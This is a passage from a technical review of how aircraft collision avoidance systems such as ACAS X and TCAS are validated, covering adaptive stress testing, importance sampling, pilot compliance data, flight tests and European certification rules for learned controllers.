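A single bell curve has one centre, so if a system fails both when the intruder climbs fast and when it turns late, the curve may centre on the first kind of failure and almost never generate the second. The estimate would then usually be too low while appearing precise. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found such gaps in simulated road traffic. In one comparison, the cross-entropy method scored 0.48 for coverage of the true failures, while a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, scored 0.90. In another scenario, with widely scattered failures, the cross-entropy method produced no failures.

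### An opponent inside the simulator

The cross-entropy method, as described here, treats each encounter as a single draw. Adaptive stress testing treats it as a sequence of small random events and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. The method uses reinforcement learning to choose events that make the avoidance system fail, not to train the system itself.

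Normally, the simulator decides at random each second how the pilots will fly. In adaptive stress testing, the opponent makes those choices, x, and looks for the path that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} m(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the path ends in an NMAC}$$

where s is the state of the simulation and m again comes from the encounter model. For each second, the opponent receives log m(x|s) as a reward. At the end, it receives a further reward, usually zero, if there was an NMAC, and loses the miss distance if there was not. The logarithms are there because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product.

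Suppose that each second an aircraft has a 92% chance of keeping its vertical rate and a 5% chance of a particular change. A 50-second path that reaches an NMAC after one such change scores −7.1, and one that needs ten changes scores −33.3. A path with no changes and a 600 ft miss scores −604. The opponent therefore looks first for any NMAC, then for a more likely one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read or reset. The opponent worked around this by choosing random seeds, the numbers that determine a random number generator's output. Replaying the same seeds recreates the encounter second by second.

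The opponent explored the possible seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree in which each level is one second of flight. At each branching point, s, it either tries a new seed or returns to the known seed, a, with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Q is the average score of paths through that seed so far, and N is the number of visits. The second term favours seeds the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. When the search leaves the known tree, it simulates the remaining seconds at random, then uses the final score to update every branch on the path.

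### What the opponent found in ACAS X

In the two-aircraft experiment, the American correlated model supplied 100 starting positions and the probability of each manoeuvre. The sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed every first advisory after exactly five seconds and every later one after three. The opponent controlled both aircraft's turns and speed changes throughout, and their climbs and descents whenever the pilots were not responding to an advisory.

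The search used 2,000 simulated runs from each of 100 starting positions and found an NMAC from 18 of those positions. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, given equal computing time on a laptop, found none. The 18% is the search's success rate, not an estimate of risk. The other 82 positions were not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed an NMAC that was possible.

Several failures happened in the same way. ACAS X issued a climb advisory to one aircraft while it was still above the other. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so when the pilot obeyed, the climb led back towards the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the pilot's three-second delay left too little time for the reversal to work. In other cases, an aircraft turned at one and a half times the standard rate, or a pilot accelerated hard against the advisory before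 obeying it.

A separate experiment placed three aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all flying towards the centre. The search found an NMAC from 25 of 100 such starts. In some of these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it. Because all three had received conflicting messages, ACAS X instructed them to follow the same vertical rate, and they met near the centre. The developers already knew of the problem, and Lee and colleagues report that both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

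### Finding where one system fails and another does not

Regulators replacing TCAS with ACAS X also needed to know whether the new system would fail where the old one succeeds. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel, one with each system, and fed both the same seeds. The opponent was rewarded for an NMAC with ACAS X, for a wide miss with TCAS, and for keeping both paths likely. When the two systems gave different advisories, the encounters diverged even with the same seeds.

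The search ran for three hours on a single processor from each of 2,700 starting positions, or about 8,100 processor-hours, and kept the ten best paths from each start. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained an NMAC with ACAS X, and they came from only 10 starting positions. Lee and colleagues also ran the reverse search, for encounters that lead to an NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X, and found 39 paths from 22 positions.

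These counts agree with other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but they are a poor measure of how much safer. Paths from the same start can be nearly identical, and the totals depend on how well the search worked against each system.

The individual encounters reveal failure mechanisms that a risk ratio would not have. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at over 70 ft per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened an advisory in the original direction, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In other encounters, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. Lee and colleagues explain that ACAS X alerts late to avoid unnecessary advisories, which can be a disadvantage when vertical rates are high. TCAS had a different characteristic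 failure, in which late reversals and pilot delays together made the aircraft cross in altitude three times.

### Training on dangerous cases

The same approach can improve a system as well as test it. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to spot intruding aircraft in camera images and passed its detections to a controller loosely based on ACAS X. They used supervised learning on labelled images, so the study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

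They generated more training images for the states in which a detection error matters most. If ρ(s, ε) is the expected cost of making error ε in state s, each state receives the weight

$$w(s)=\max_{\varepsilon}\rho(s,\varepsilon)-\rho(s,0)$$

Suppose that two seconds before a collision, the risk is 1.00 if the network misses the intruder and 0.99 if the network detects it. The state's weight is the difference between these risks, which is only 0.01 because detection comes too late to help much. In a second state, the aircraft has just enough time to escape, and a miss raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.60, so the weight is 0.50. The generator therefore draws the second state 50 times as often, although the first is more dangerous.

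The test used 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance. The network trained on the weighted images allowed 33% fewer NMACs than a baseline trained on 10,000 images with the intruder placed uniformly across the field of view. Also penalising risky errors more heavily during training increased the reduction to 37%.

Both figures apply to a demanding set of straight-line encounters, in which an NMAC means that the aircraft come within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally. The baseline's images were evenly spread rather than realistic, so the study doesn't show that targeted data are better than representative data. It also focused on missed intruders because false detections don't raise the collision risk, although they can cause needless manoeuvres. *AVOIDDS*, the follow-up benchmark by Smyers, Katz and colleagues, adds 72,000 simulated images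 with varied weather, light and locations. It also includes an encounter simulator, because the detector that scores best on images doesn't always prevent the most collisions.

Designers can add danger to a reinforcement learner's training in two ways. They can start more encounters in dangerous positions while leaving the intruder's behaviour unchanged, which gives the learner more practice where it needs it and keeps the consequences of each action realistic. They can also let an opponent steer the intruder, but this changes those consequences.

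In the opening section's example, issuing no advisory was best because an advisory carried a penalty of 0.01 and cut the NMAC risk only from 0.5% to 0.1%. If a hostile intruder raises those risks to 5% and 1%, the expected reward is −0.05 without an advisory and −0.02 with one, so the learner issues the advisory. A controller trained this way would alert crews unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

Research on cars has taken this further. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes closed-loop adversarial training, which turns recorded traffic into dangerous scenarios, trains the driving policy on them, and generates new scenarios to challenge the improved policy. Extra caution doesn't always cause delays. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a planner that anticipated generated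 failures at a simulated junction had fewer failures and fewer delays than a standard car-following controller.

### When the model misjudges how rare the danger is

Importance sampling gives the correct probability according to the encounter model, which may itself be wrong. Suppose that 99.9% of encounters are common ones with an NMAC probability of 10⁻⁶, and 0.1% are rare ones with a probability of 10⁻². The total risk is

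$$0.999\times10^{-6}+0.001\times10^{-2}\approx1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Plain sampling would need about 9.1 million encounters to estimate the probability of an NMAC to within 10%. If rare encounters make up a tenth of the sample, each NMAC among them has a weight of 0.01, and about one million encounters are enough.

Now suppose that rare encounters actually make up 0.5% of traffic. The true risk is

$$0.995\times10^{-6}+0.005\times10^{-2}\approx5.1\times10^{-5}$$

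Both methods would still give 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because both use the model's 0.1%. Reweighting greatly reduces the number of encounters needed, but it doesn't correct the model's error. Running a hundred million weighted encounters would reduce the sampling error to 1%, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of 4.6.

The error can also change which system looks safer. A second system might have a higher NMAC probability in common encounters, 8 × 10⁻⁶, but a lower one in rare encounters, 5 × 10⁻³. If rare encounters are 0.1% of traffic, its total risk is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly higher than the first system's. If they are 0.5%, its risk is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, clearly lower than the first system's. The ranking changes when the share of rare encounters passes about 0.14%. Real comparisons also depend on the traffic. In the tests that Lee and colleagues quote, ACAS X reduced the NMAC probability by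 17% to 20% compared with TCAS on two broad sets of encounters, but by 54% on SA01.

One partial remedy is to report results separately for each kind of encounter. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) gives a drone avoidance system's risk ratio for each type of aircraft, so that others can apply the figures to airspace with a different traffic mix. In the example above, the probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² would remain valid, and only the shares would need correcting. But this works only if each type of aircraft behaves in the new airspace as it did in the simulator.

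### Useful failures and implausible ones

Supporters of searching reply that engineers can learn from a failure without knowing exactly how often it occurs. The three-aircraft deadlock, for example, exposed a flaw in the coordination rules, and the case for correcting that flaw hardly depends on whether the deadlock would happen once in a million years or once in ten million.

The reply is weaker when correcting a failure makes the system perform worse in other encounters. The search also found encounters in which two aircraft were flying level and safely separated until one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other. ACAS X could alert earlier to protect against this, but it would then also alert in many level passes where neither aircraft was going to manoeuvre. To decide whether earlier alerts are worthwhile, designers have to know how often pilots make such sudden manoeuvres.

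The search is least reliable on this point because it looks for the failure with the highest probability under the model, and so favours manoeuvres whose probability the model overestimates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator exaggerated sudden accelerations. Real crews would already have had a traffic alert, but the simulated pilots flew as if they had received none.

The later study of ACAS X and TCAS had to add a penalty to stop the opponent from repeatedly choosing pilots who accelerate hard against their advisories. Lee and colleagues judged that all 28 NMAC paths in which only ACAS X failed were operationally rare. In one, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

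The most likely path can also be a poor guide to total risk. Suppose one path to an NMAC has probability 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 other paths have probability 10⁻¹⁰ each. The search will return the first path, although the others together are 100 times as likely.

Some newer methods tie generated cases more closely to real events. *AutoODD* (2025) searches for the conditions in which a real camera-based avoidance system fails, and moves the aircraft in its scenes along tracks from recorded video. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) uses a language model to draft test scenarios for small drones from the model's knowledge of past incidents. Neither measures how often its scenarios occur.

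*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes an annual drone-testing competition in which entrants place box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 m area. They score points for how close the drone comes to the obstacles and how varied the layouts are. The likelihood of a layout does not affect the score, so an entrant can win with layouts that no drone is likely to meet.

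## The case for requiring evidence from real flight

Encounter models and failure searches both test a controller inside a simulator. If the simulator's builders overlook something that crews do or a kind of sensor error, running more encounters won't show how the controller handles it. Supporters of flight evidence therefore want part of the proof to come from real aircraft, and some also want the most critical learned controllers to train in a real or high-fidelity environment.

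Their case rests mainly on two things that simulators tend to simplify: how pilots respond to advisories, and how sensor errors affect them.

### The crew at Überlingen

In July 2002, a Russian-built charter airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the charter crew to descend. TCAS told the charter crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The charter crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

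TCAS chooses its advisories on the assumption that crews comply after the standard five-second delay. Validation studies usually add one alternative, in which a crew ignores its advisory and stays on its original path. The cargo jet's descent would have separated the two aircraft if the charter had stayed level, but it led to the collision because the charter descended too.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), issued the same month, describes a similar event. Two airliners were flying head-on at 7,000 ft, slightly less than 5 nautical miles apart, when a busy controller told one of them to descend. A few seconds later, the other received a TCAS advisory to descend, and its pilot followed it. Katz and colleagues explain that under current procedures, an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, and controllers stop directing an aircraft once they know that its crew is responding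 to an advisory.

### What crews do with an advisory

The five-second delay is about right for the average crew that responds. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) cites cockpit recordings of 79 advisories from four European airlines. The average delay was close to five seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, although most crews accelerated more gently than the standard assumes. A fixed delay leaves out this variation and, more seriously, the crews that respond weakly, do nothing or go the wrong way.

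Estimates of how often crews follow advisories vary widely. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used European radar data from nine million flight hours and classified 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as ignored or flown opposite to. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%. But Stroeve reports that when EUROCONTROL's analysts counted weak responses separately, they found that crews had ignored or opposed only 10% of initial advisories. A survey of 3,800 pilots led to a similar estimate of about 11%.

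American data show that pilots' responses also depend on the situation. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, examined 80,955 recorded encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 ft per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a lenient test for advisories that require 1,500 ft per minute. Only 56% of crews met it. The share fell to 29% when the advisory required crews to reverse an existing climb or descent, and to 7% when that happened on an approach to parallel runways.

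Many of these refusals were probably reasonable. A pilot landing on a parallel runway can often see the other aircraft, and climbing would mean abandoning the landing. But the pattern makes an average response rate misleading. In an invented example, half of all encounters carry a 10% risk of an NMAC, the other half carry a 2% risk, and responding removes the risk entirely. If 66% of crews respond in each half, the overall risk is about 2.0%. If 50% respond in the dangerous half and 82% in the safer half, the average response rate is still 66%, but the overall risk is about 2.7%.

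In nearly four million simulated encounters, Londner and Moss found that their estimate of collision risk rose when they replaced an average response rate with one specific to each encounter. But real flight data can also be unrepresentative. The radars recorded mostly safe encounters, so Londner and Moss had to assume that crews behave the same way in dangerous ones.

### How far the estimated risk moves

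Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), measured how much these assumptions matter using an agent-based model, in which each aircraft's sensors, avoidance system and pilot are separate components that interact during an encounter.

Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters at 12,000 ft, all of which would have ended in an NMAC without an avoidance system. The aircraft flew straight in the first set, turned in the second, changed vertical rate in the third and did both in the fourth. Both aircraft had the same system, either TCAS or a development version of ACAS Xa. Stroeve ran each encounter 20 times when sensor errors or pilot behaviour were random, making a million runs per set. The table shows the results for the fourth set, where most of the estimates were highest.

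| Assumptions | NMACs per 10,000 encounters, TCAS | NMACs per 10,000 encounters, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors, standard pilots | 31 | 20 |
| Sensor errors, standard pilots | 39 | 34 |
| Sensor errors, all pilots respond but with varying delay and acceleration | 46 | 49 |
| As above, but each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory and may follow a later one | 76 | 95 |
| As above, but a crew that ignores the first advisory ignores them all | 195 | 211 |
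| Sensor errors, one standard crew, one that never responds | 333 | 398 |

With perfect sensors and standard pilots, ACAS Xa had about a third fewer NMACs than TCAS. When the pilots' timing varied, it had slightly more than TCAS. This reversal did not occur in the sets with only turns or only changes of vertical rate, but ACAS Xa was more sensitive to timing there too. In the set with only turns, varying the pilots' timing raised ACAS Xa's NMACs about sixfold, from 0.5 to 2.8 per 10,000, while those with TCAS rose from 21 to 23.

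The estimated risk more than doubles depending on which of the two kinds of reluctant crew is assumed, and the evidence for choosing between them conflicts. Fortune (2015) reported a EUROCONTROL study in which about 25% of pilots responded wrongly to a first warning and 36% to follow-up warnings. The later European radar data instead show better compliance with follow-up warnings than with first ones.

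A short calculation reproduces most of the effect of refusals. If each crew responds with probability r, independently of the other, then

$$P(\text{NMAC})=r^2A+2r(1-r)B+(1-r)^2$$

where A is the probability of an NMAC when both crews respond and B when only one does. The last term has no factor because every encounter in the set ends in an NMAC if neither crew responds. For TCAS, A is 0.0039 and B is 0.0333. With r = 0.9, the formula gives 192 NMACs per 10,000, close to Stroeve's 195. The usual method in validation studies is to compute rA + (1 − r)B, which leaves out the case where neither crew responds and gives only 69.

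With r = 0.62, the response rate that Londner and Moss found away from parallel approaches, the full formula gives about 1,620 for TCAS and 1,650 for ACAS Xa. The assumed response rate matters far more than the choice of system. These figures are not forecasts for real airspace. Crews often decline an advisory because they can see that the other aircraft is no threat, and the encounters came from uniform distributions that don't reflect how common each kind is. Even this model includes no pilot who deliberately manoeuvres against an advisory, as the charter crew did at Überlingen.

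### Small errors, different advisories

Validation studies have usually accounted for altimeter errors after the simulation. They run each encounter with perfect altimeters, record the vertical distance d at closest approach, and calculate the chance that errors would have brought the true distance below 100 ft:

$$P(\text{NMAC}\mid d)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{100-d}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-100-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

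Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the two aircraft's combined error, about 76 ft at 12,000 ft. The formula applies when the aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally. The chance of an NMAC is 2.4% if d is 250 ft and practically zero if d is over 1,000 ft.

This works only if the errors don't change the advisories. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve gives an example in which two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and only one crew responds. With perfect sensors, ACAS Xa tells that crew to keep descending, then reverses to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart. With small sensor errors, it can instead tell the crew to descend faster, which results in an NMAC.

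When Stroeve simulated the altimeter errors directly, the estimated number of NMACs rose by 6% to 8% for TCAS and by 10% to 63% for ACAS Xa, except in straight encounters, where there were almost no NMACs. The 63% rise was from a small base, from about 40 to 66 per million. Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to results that relied on the shortcut. Stroeve does not test this explanation, but such overfitting is hard to detect with the same simulator used to design the system.

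Pilots and advisories can also interact in unexpected ways. In another ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 659 ft apart when both crews responded normally and 450 ft apart when one did nothing, but there was an NMAC when that crew responded slowly. Just as the slow crew began to follow its original instruction to level off, ACAS Xa reversed its advisories, telling that crew to descend and the prompt one to climb.

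### Remote pilots and ACAS Xu

Drone pilots have more decisions to make. A few minutes before closest approach, ACAS Xu starts to show the remote pilot which headings and vertical rates to avoid. The pilot chooses a manoeuvre, often after consulting a controller, and receives a resolution advisory only if the danger persists.

In *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean simulated 36 encounters between two drones under 15 sets of assumptions. Depending on the set, the pilots followed the early guidance, the advisories or both, and they turned, changed height or did both. Their usual delay was either 4.5 seconds or 14.5 seconds, with the longer delay including ten seconds for talking to a controller.

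Faster responses were not always better. In one encounter, the drones got past each other with the longer delay but deadlocked with the shorter one. Each kept turning away and then back towards its course as soon as the guidance allowed, until the simulation ended. Adding sensor errors broke the deadlock in three runs out of ten.

The safety results also depended on the assumptions about pilots and sensors. When pilots followed only the early guidance, responded after the longer delay and changed only height, at least one of the 360 runs with sensor errors contained an NMAC. When they also followed the advisories, the drones always stayed at least 600 ft apart vertically or 3,000 ft apart horizontally. Even where no NMAC occurred, sensor errors led to more advisories. When pilots responded quickly and only by turning, no encounter led to an advisory with perfect sensors, but 15.6% of runs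 did with realistic errors.

Stroeve and colleagues compare their assumptions with an earlier trial in which people flew simulated drones. The pilots took an average of 17 seconds to respond to guidance, including time spent talking to a controller. They followed 94% of initial turn advisories but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. Real pilots or controllers might use their judgement to break a deadlock, but an autopilot that strictly follows the guidance could remain stuck.

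All the NLR results come from simulation, and Stroeve's main recommendation is better simulation. The results support the case for flight evidence only indirectly, by showing how much a simulation depends on inputs that must come from outside it.

### What flight tests found

During the development of ACAS Xa, according to Katz and colleagues, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The team found several performance problems, collected pilots' opinions of the alerts, and used the data to correct and validate the simulation tools.

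ACAS Xa then flew across the United States for nine months in unscripted traffic as part of an operational evaluation. The evaluation led to changes in the logic for traffic alerts and further adjustments to the tracking software. A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s, the Limited Implementation Program, exposed several surveillance problems and led to changes in alerting, including a higher minimum altitude for alerts.

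These findings mostly concern tracking and alerts, the areas where ordinary flying provides the most evidence. An aircraft flying nonstop for nine months would log about 6,600 hours and, at the European rate of one resolution advisory per 7,250 flight hours, would probably receive at most one. But it would track other aircraft almost continuously. Katz and colleagues don't say how serious the problems were or whether a better simulator could have found them.

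### Monitoring after approval

Real flights continue to provide evidence once a system is in service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory, and ground stations can match it with radar tracks. The American network that Londner and Moss used had 21 radars and had recorded more than 550,000 encounters since 2008. In one analysis of American radar data, 51% of advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 ft of altitude. This kind of monitoring helped the developers of ACAS X reduce unwanted alerts.

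Evidence from real flight can also show conditions that a simulation may not include. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that some aircraft fly in core European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic alerts.

Most of the American radars update only every 4.6 seconds, too slowly to measure a pilot's response delay precisely. Radar recordings also omit controllers' instructions, so in a case like Überlingen they would show that a crew had disobeyed TCAS but not why. Airlines can get more detailed data from their aircraft's recorders, and IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* explains how to use those data to check compliance.

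### What a flight programme can establish

Defenders of simulation rightly reply that flight tests can't measure collision risk, because scripted encounters are few and deliberately safe. Katz and colleagues say that developmental flights are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

Even a perfect record over 279 encounters would only rule out failure rates above about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. If each encounter has a probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 1.1% limit would apply only to encounters like the ones flown. Unscripted flying avoids this restriction but takes far longer. TCAS at its best has one NMAC in about 1.2 million flight hours, and showing with 95% confidence that a new system is no worse would take about 3.6 million hours without an NMAC.

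Real flights are much better for measuring common events. EUROCONTROL's compliance study covered 1,176 advisories, enough to estimate a response rate to within about three percentage points, if analysts agree on what counts as a response. Sensor errors are even easier to measure, since every flight produces thousands of readings. Engineers can put the measured response rates and sensor errors into a simulator to calculate how often they lead to an NMAC.

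Rare behaviour is still hard to measure. If one crew in 10,000 reacted dangerously, a sample of 1,176 advisories would probably contain no examples. A single recorded case can prove that the behaviour exists, as Überlingen did, but it can't show how often the simulation should include it.

A controller that steers the aircraft itself does not rely on the crew on board to follow advisories, but the intruder's crew may still be reluctant to follow theirs. The controller's designers can take response rates from existing TCAS data, but those describe how crews react to TCAS advisories in today's traffic. Evidence of how crews react when the other aircraft is flying a learned policy can come only from real encounters or from simulator trials with real pilots.

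## What match between simulator and airspace regulators ask for

Supporters of all three positions use simulators, so they all need to know how closely a simulator must match real airspace before a regulator will accept its results. Neither of the two main Western regulators has settled this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The European regulator has published a draft, and the American FAA decides project by project. University researchers in Delft and York have proposed their own requirements, but these have no official standing.

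### Europe's rules for data sets

Issue 02 of EASA's guidance, from 2024, addresses this match through objectives for data. The applicant, usually the company that wants approval, first defines the parameters of the ODD, with their ranges and dependencies (objective DA-03), and experts review them. The applicant then writes requirements for the data (DA-04), including how complete and representative they must be and how independent the test data must be of the training data. Next, the applicant collects data that fit the ODD, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and checks them against the requirements. This check falls under objectives DM-07 and DM-08, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American rules by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies.

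EASA suggests ways to comply with each objective. For representativeness, it suggests verifying that the data were "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space" (DM-07-2). Uniform sampling normally means that every region is equally likely, as in set B of the opening section's table, but the words in brackets seem to mean a distribution like set A's, where each kind of encounter has its real share. To check completeness, the applicant can divide the ODD into multidimensional boxes and count the data points in each. EASA sets no minimum count and expects experts to judge each case.

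The "right distribution" is the one specified in the applicant's own ODD. A company could copy CREME's distributions into its ODD, draw its training encounters from CREME, and pass the check without finding out whether CREME matches real airspace. The experts who review the ODD could object, but the objectives set no numerical limit for them to apply. EASA lists the lack of reliable information about real distributions as a major difficulty in assessing completeness.

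An applicant may also make the ODD narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates, so that the system uses the learned component only where it performs well. This is practical for a camera that guides landings, because the crew can stop using it in fog. The approach suits collision avoidance less well, because the system can't control which aircraft it encounters. It would have to detect an encounter outside the ODD and switch to another form of protection within the last minute before a possible collision.

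Issue 02 partly supports each of the three positions. Its demand for representative data favours simulators fitted to flight records, while its demands for completeness and for attention to edge and corner cases favour searching. Supporters of flight evidence can cite its rule that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. An applicant with a collision avoidance system could hardly follow that rule as written, because EUROCONTROL found only 86 very close encounters in 12 million flight hours of radar data. Nearly all the dangerous test cases would have to be synthetic.

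EASA makes one exception, which allows test data for surrogate models (fast approximations of slower models) to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The exception seems to fit the neural networks that compress ACAS X tables, because engineers can compare each output with the table. A reinforcement learner has no such table to copy, and it is still an open question whether its actions work in real traffic.

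### Why reinforcement learning fits these rules badly

The rules are written as if the data exist before training starts, but a reinforcement learner produces its data by acting. Suppose that 1,000 training encounters all begin with a level intruder five miles away. Early in training, the controller turns almost at random, and in 100 of them the aircraft pass within 1,000 ft of each other. Later it turns away promptly, and only two encounters come that close. The network is now learning from a different distribution of states, even though the distribution of starting positions is the same. An applicant can compare the starting positions and the intruders' behaviour with the ODD, but has no fixed set of states to compare with it.

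The training data aren't independent either, because each second of an encounter follows from the one before. This affects another of EASA's objectives, LM-04, which asks for a limit on the gap between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. One formula that EASA gives for this limit is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where G is the gap, N is the number of training samples, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a set of patterns the model can fit. With d = 10,000, a million samples and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.23, so a model that is wrong 1% of the time in training could be wrong up to 24% of the time in operation. Reducing the limit to 0.001 would take about 170 billion samples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks. The formula also assumes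 independent samples from the distribution that the model will meet in service, which a reinforcement learner's training data are not.

Limits calculated from test results are more promising. An applicant can treat a whole encounter as one sample and draw as many independent encounters from a simulator as needed. But the resulting limit would apply only to the simulator's traffic.

Testing on real data still requires a simulator. If the controller turns left where the recorded aircraft flew straight on, the recording no longer shows what the intruder's crew would have done. Replaying the encounter therefore requires a model of the intruder's response, even if it is only the assumption that the intruder would have flown the same path.

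EASA also refuses systems that can keep learning in service, which it calls online learning. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) uses "online" for any training in which the learner interacts with its environment, including training in a simulator. A policy that learns in a simulator and stays fixed in flight does not break EASA's rule.

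The main obstacle to approval is the scope of EASA's guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency would at first accept only supervised learning completed before the system enters service. It would also exclude learned components from the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A controller that steers airliners away from collisions would probably belong in one of those levels. Under this policy, it could not be approved however realistic its simulator was.

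### The 2026 draft

In June 2026, EASA opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement contains no criteria for training environments, simulator validation or edge cases. In early December 2026, EASA's consultation page still listed the draft as a proposal.

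EASA is developing formal rules separately. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A controller with full authority to choose and carry out manoeuvres would therefore fall outside it. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

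### Delft's four levels

Ribeiro and colleagues, of Delft University of Technology, wrote their proposal because the guidance EASA published in early 2023 covered only supervised learning. They would require a closer match between simulator and airspace when a failure could do more harm and when the system acts with less human control. The requirements accumulate, so an applicant at Level A would also have to meet those of the other three levels.

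| Level | Worst foreseeable outcome | Training environment | Testing for hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Reduced safety margins that a person can cover | The applicant declares that it fairly represents real operations | The applicant declares that tests covered a fair number of cases |
| C | Less efficient operations, discomfort or a few injuries | A simulator with a proven "good degree of similarity" to real operations | Extensive tests across the expected range of operations |
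| B | Possible deaths | A simulator proven similar, with the main uncertainties and disturbances represented and tested | As for C, with safeguards against rare events |
| A | Possibly many deaths | A safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, with all possible uncertainties and disturbances tested | All operations and worst cases, with safeguards that predict hazards and detect untested situations |

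Ribeiro and colleagues assign the highest safety level, Level A, to systems that prevent aircraft from coming too close to each other, and tell applicants to choose the higher level when in doubt. An autonomous collision avoidance controller would therefore belong at Level A.

Levels C and B favour fitted simulators, whose supporters already try to prove similarity to real airspace. Level A adds the worst-case tests that supporters of searching want. It also allows training in a real environment, but a safe real environment can't contain the near-collisions the controller has to learn from, so in practice an applicant would have to choose the high-fidelity simulator.

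Probably no applicant could satisfy Level A, because an applicant who tests every disturbance on a list still can't prove that the list is complete. Europe's earlier encounter model, for example, inadvertently left out encounters like the one at Überlingen.

Level B also calls for a full analysis of all states and actions. For one intruder, this is feasible on a grid. A computer that checked a million states per second would finish the ACAS Xu turn table in eight minutes. If a second intruder multiplied the number of states by a million, the same check would take 15 years. A neural network also accepts every value between the grid points. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that full analysis of such networks is impossible and would restrict the controller to combinations of state and action that the applicant has already tested. Taken literally, this restriction would rule out almost every real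 encounter, since hardly any would repeat a tested one exactly. The applicant would have to show that the controller behaves the same way between tested points as at them.

The requirements for the controlled aircraft are easier to meet. At Level A, the controller must train with real data from the aircraft it will fly, which operators can collect by recording how quickly that aircraft climbs and turns on ordinary flights. But intruders are part of the environment, and their behaviour is much harder to verify.

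Level A also requires a new certification after any change to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues have good reason to be strict, because retraining can change what a network does in situations it already handled well. But the rule could discourage improvements in realism. A company that retrained its controller on better radar data would have to repeat the whole certification, so it might keep a controller trained on outdated traffic.

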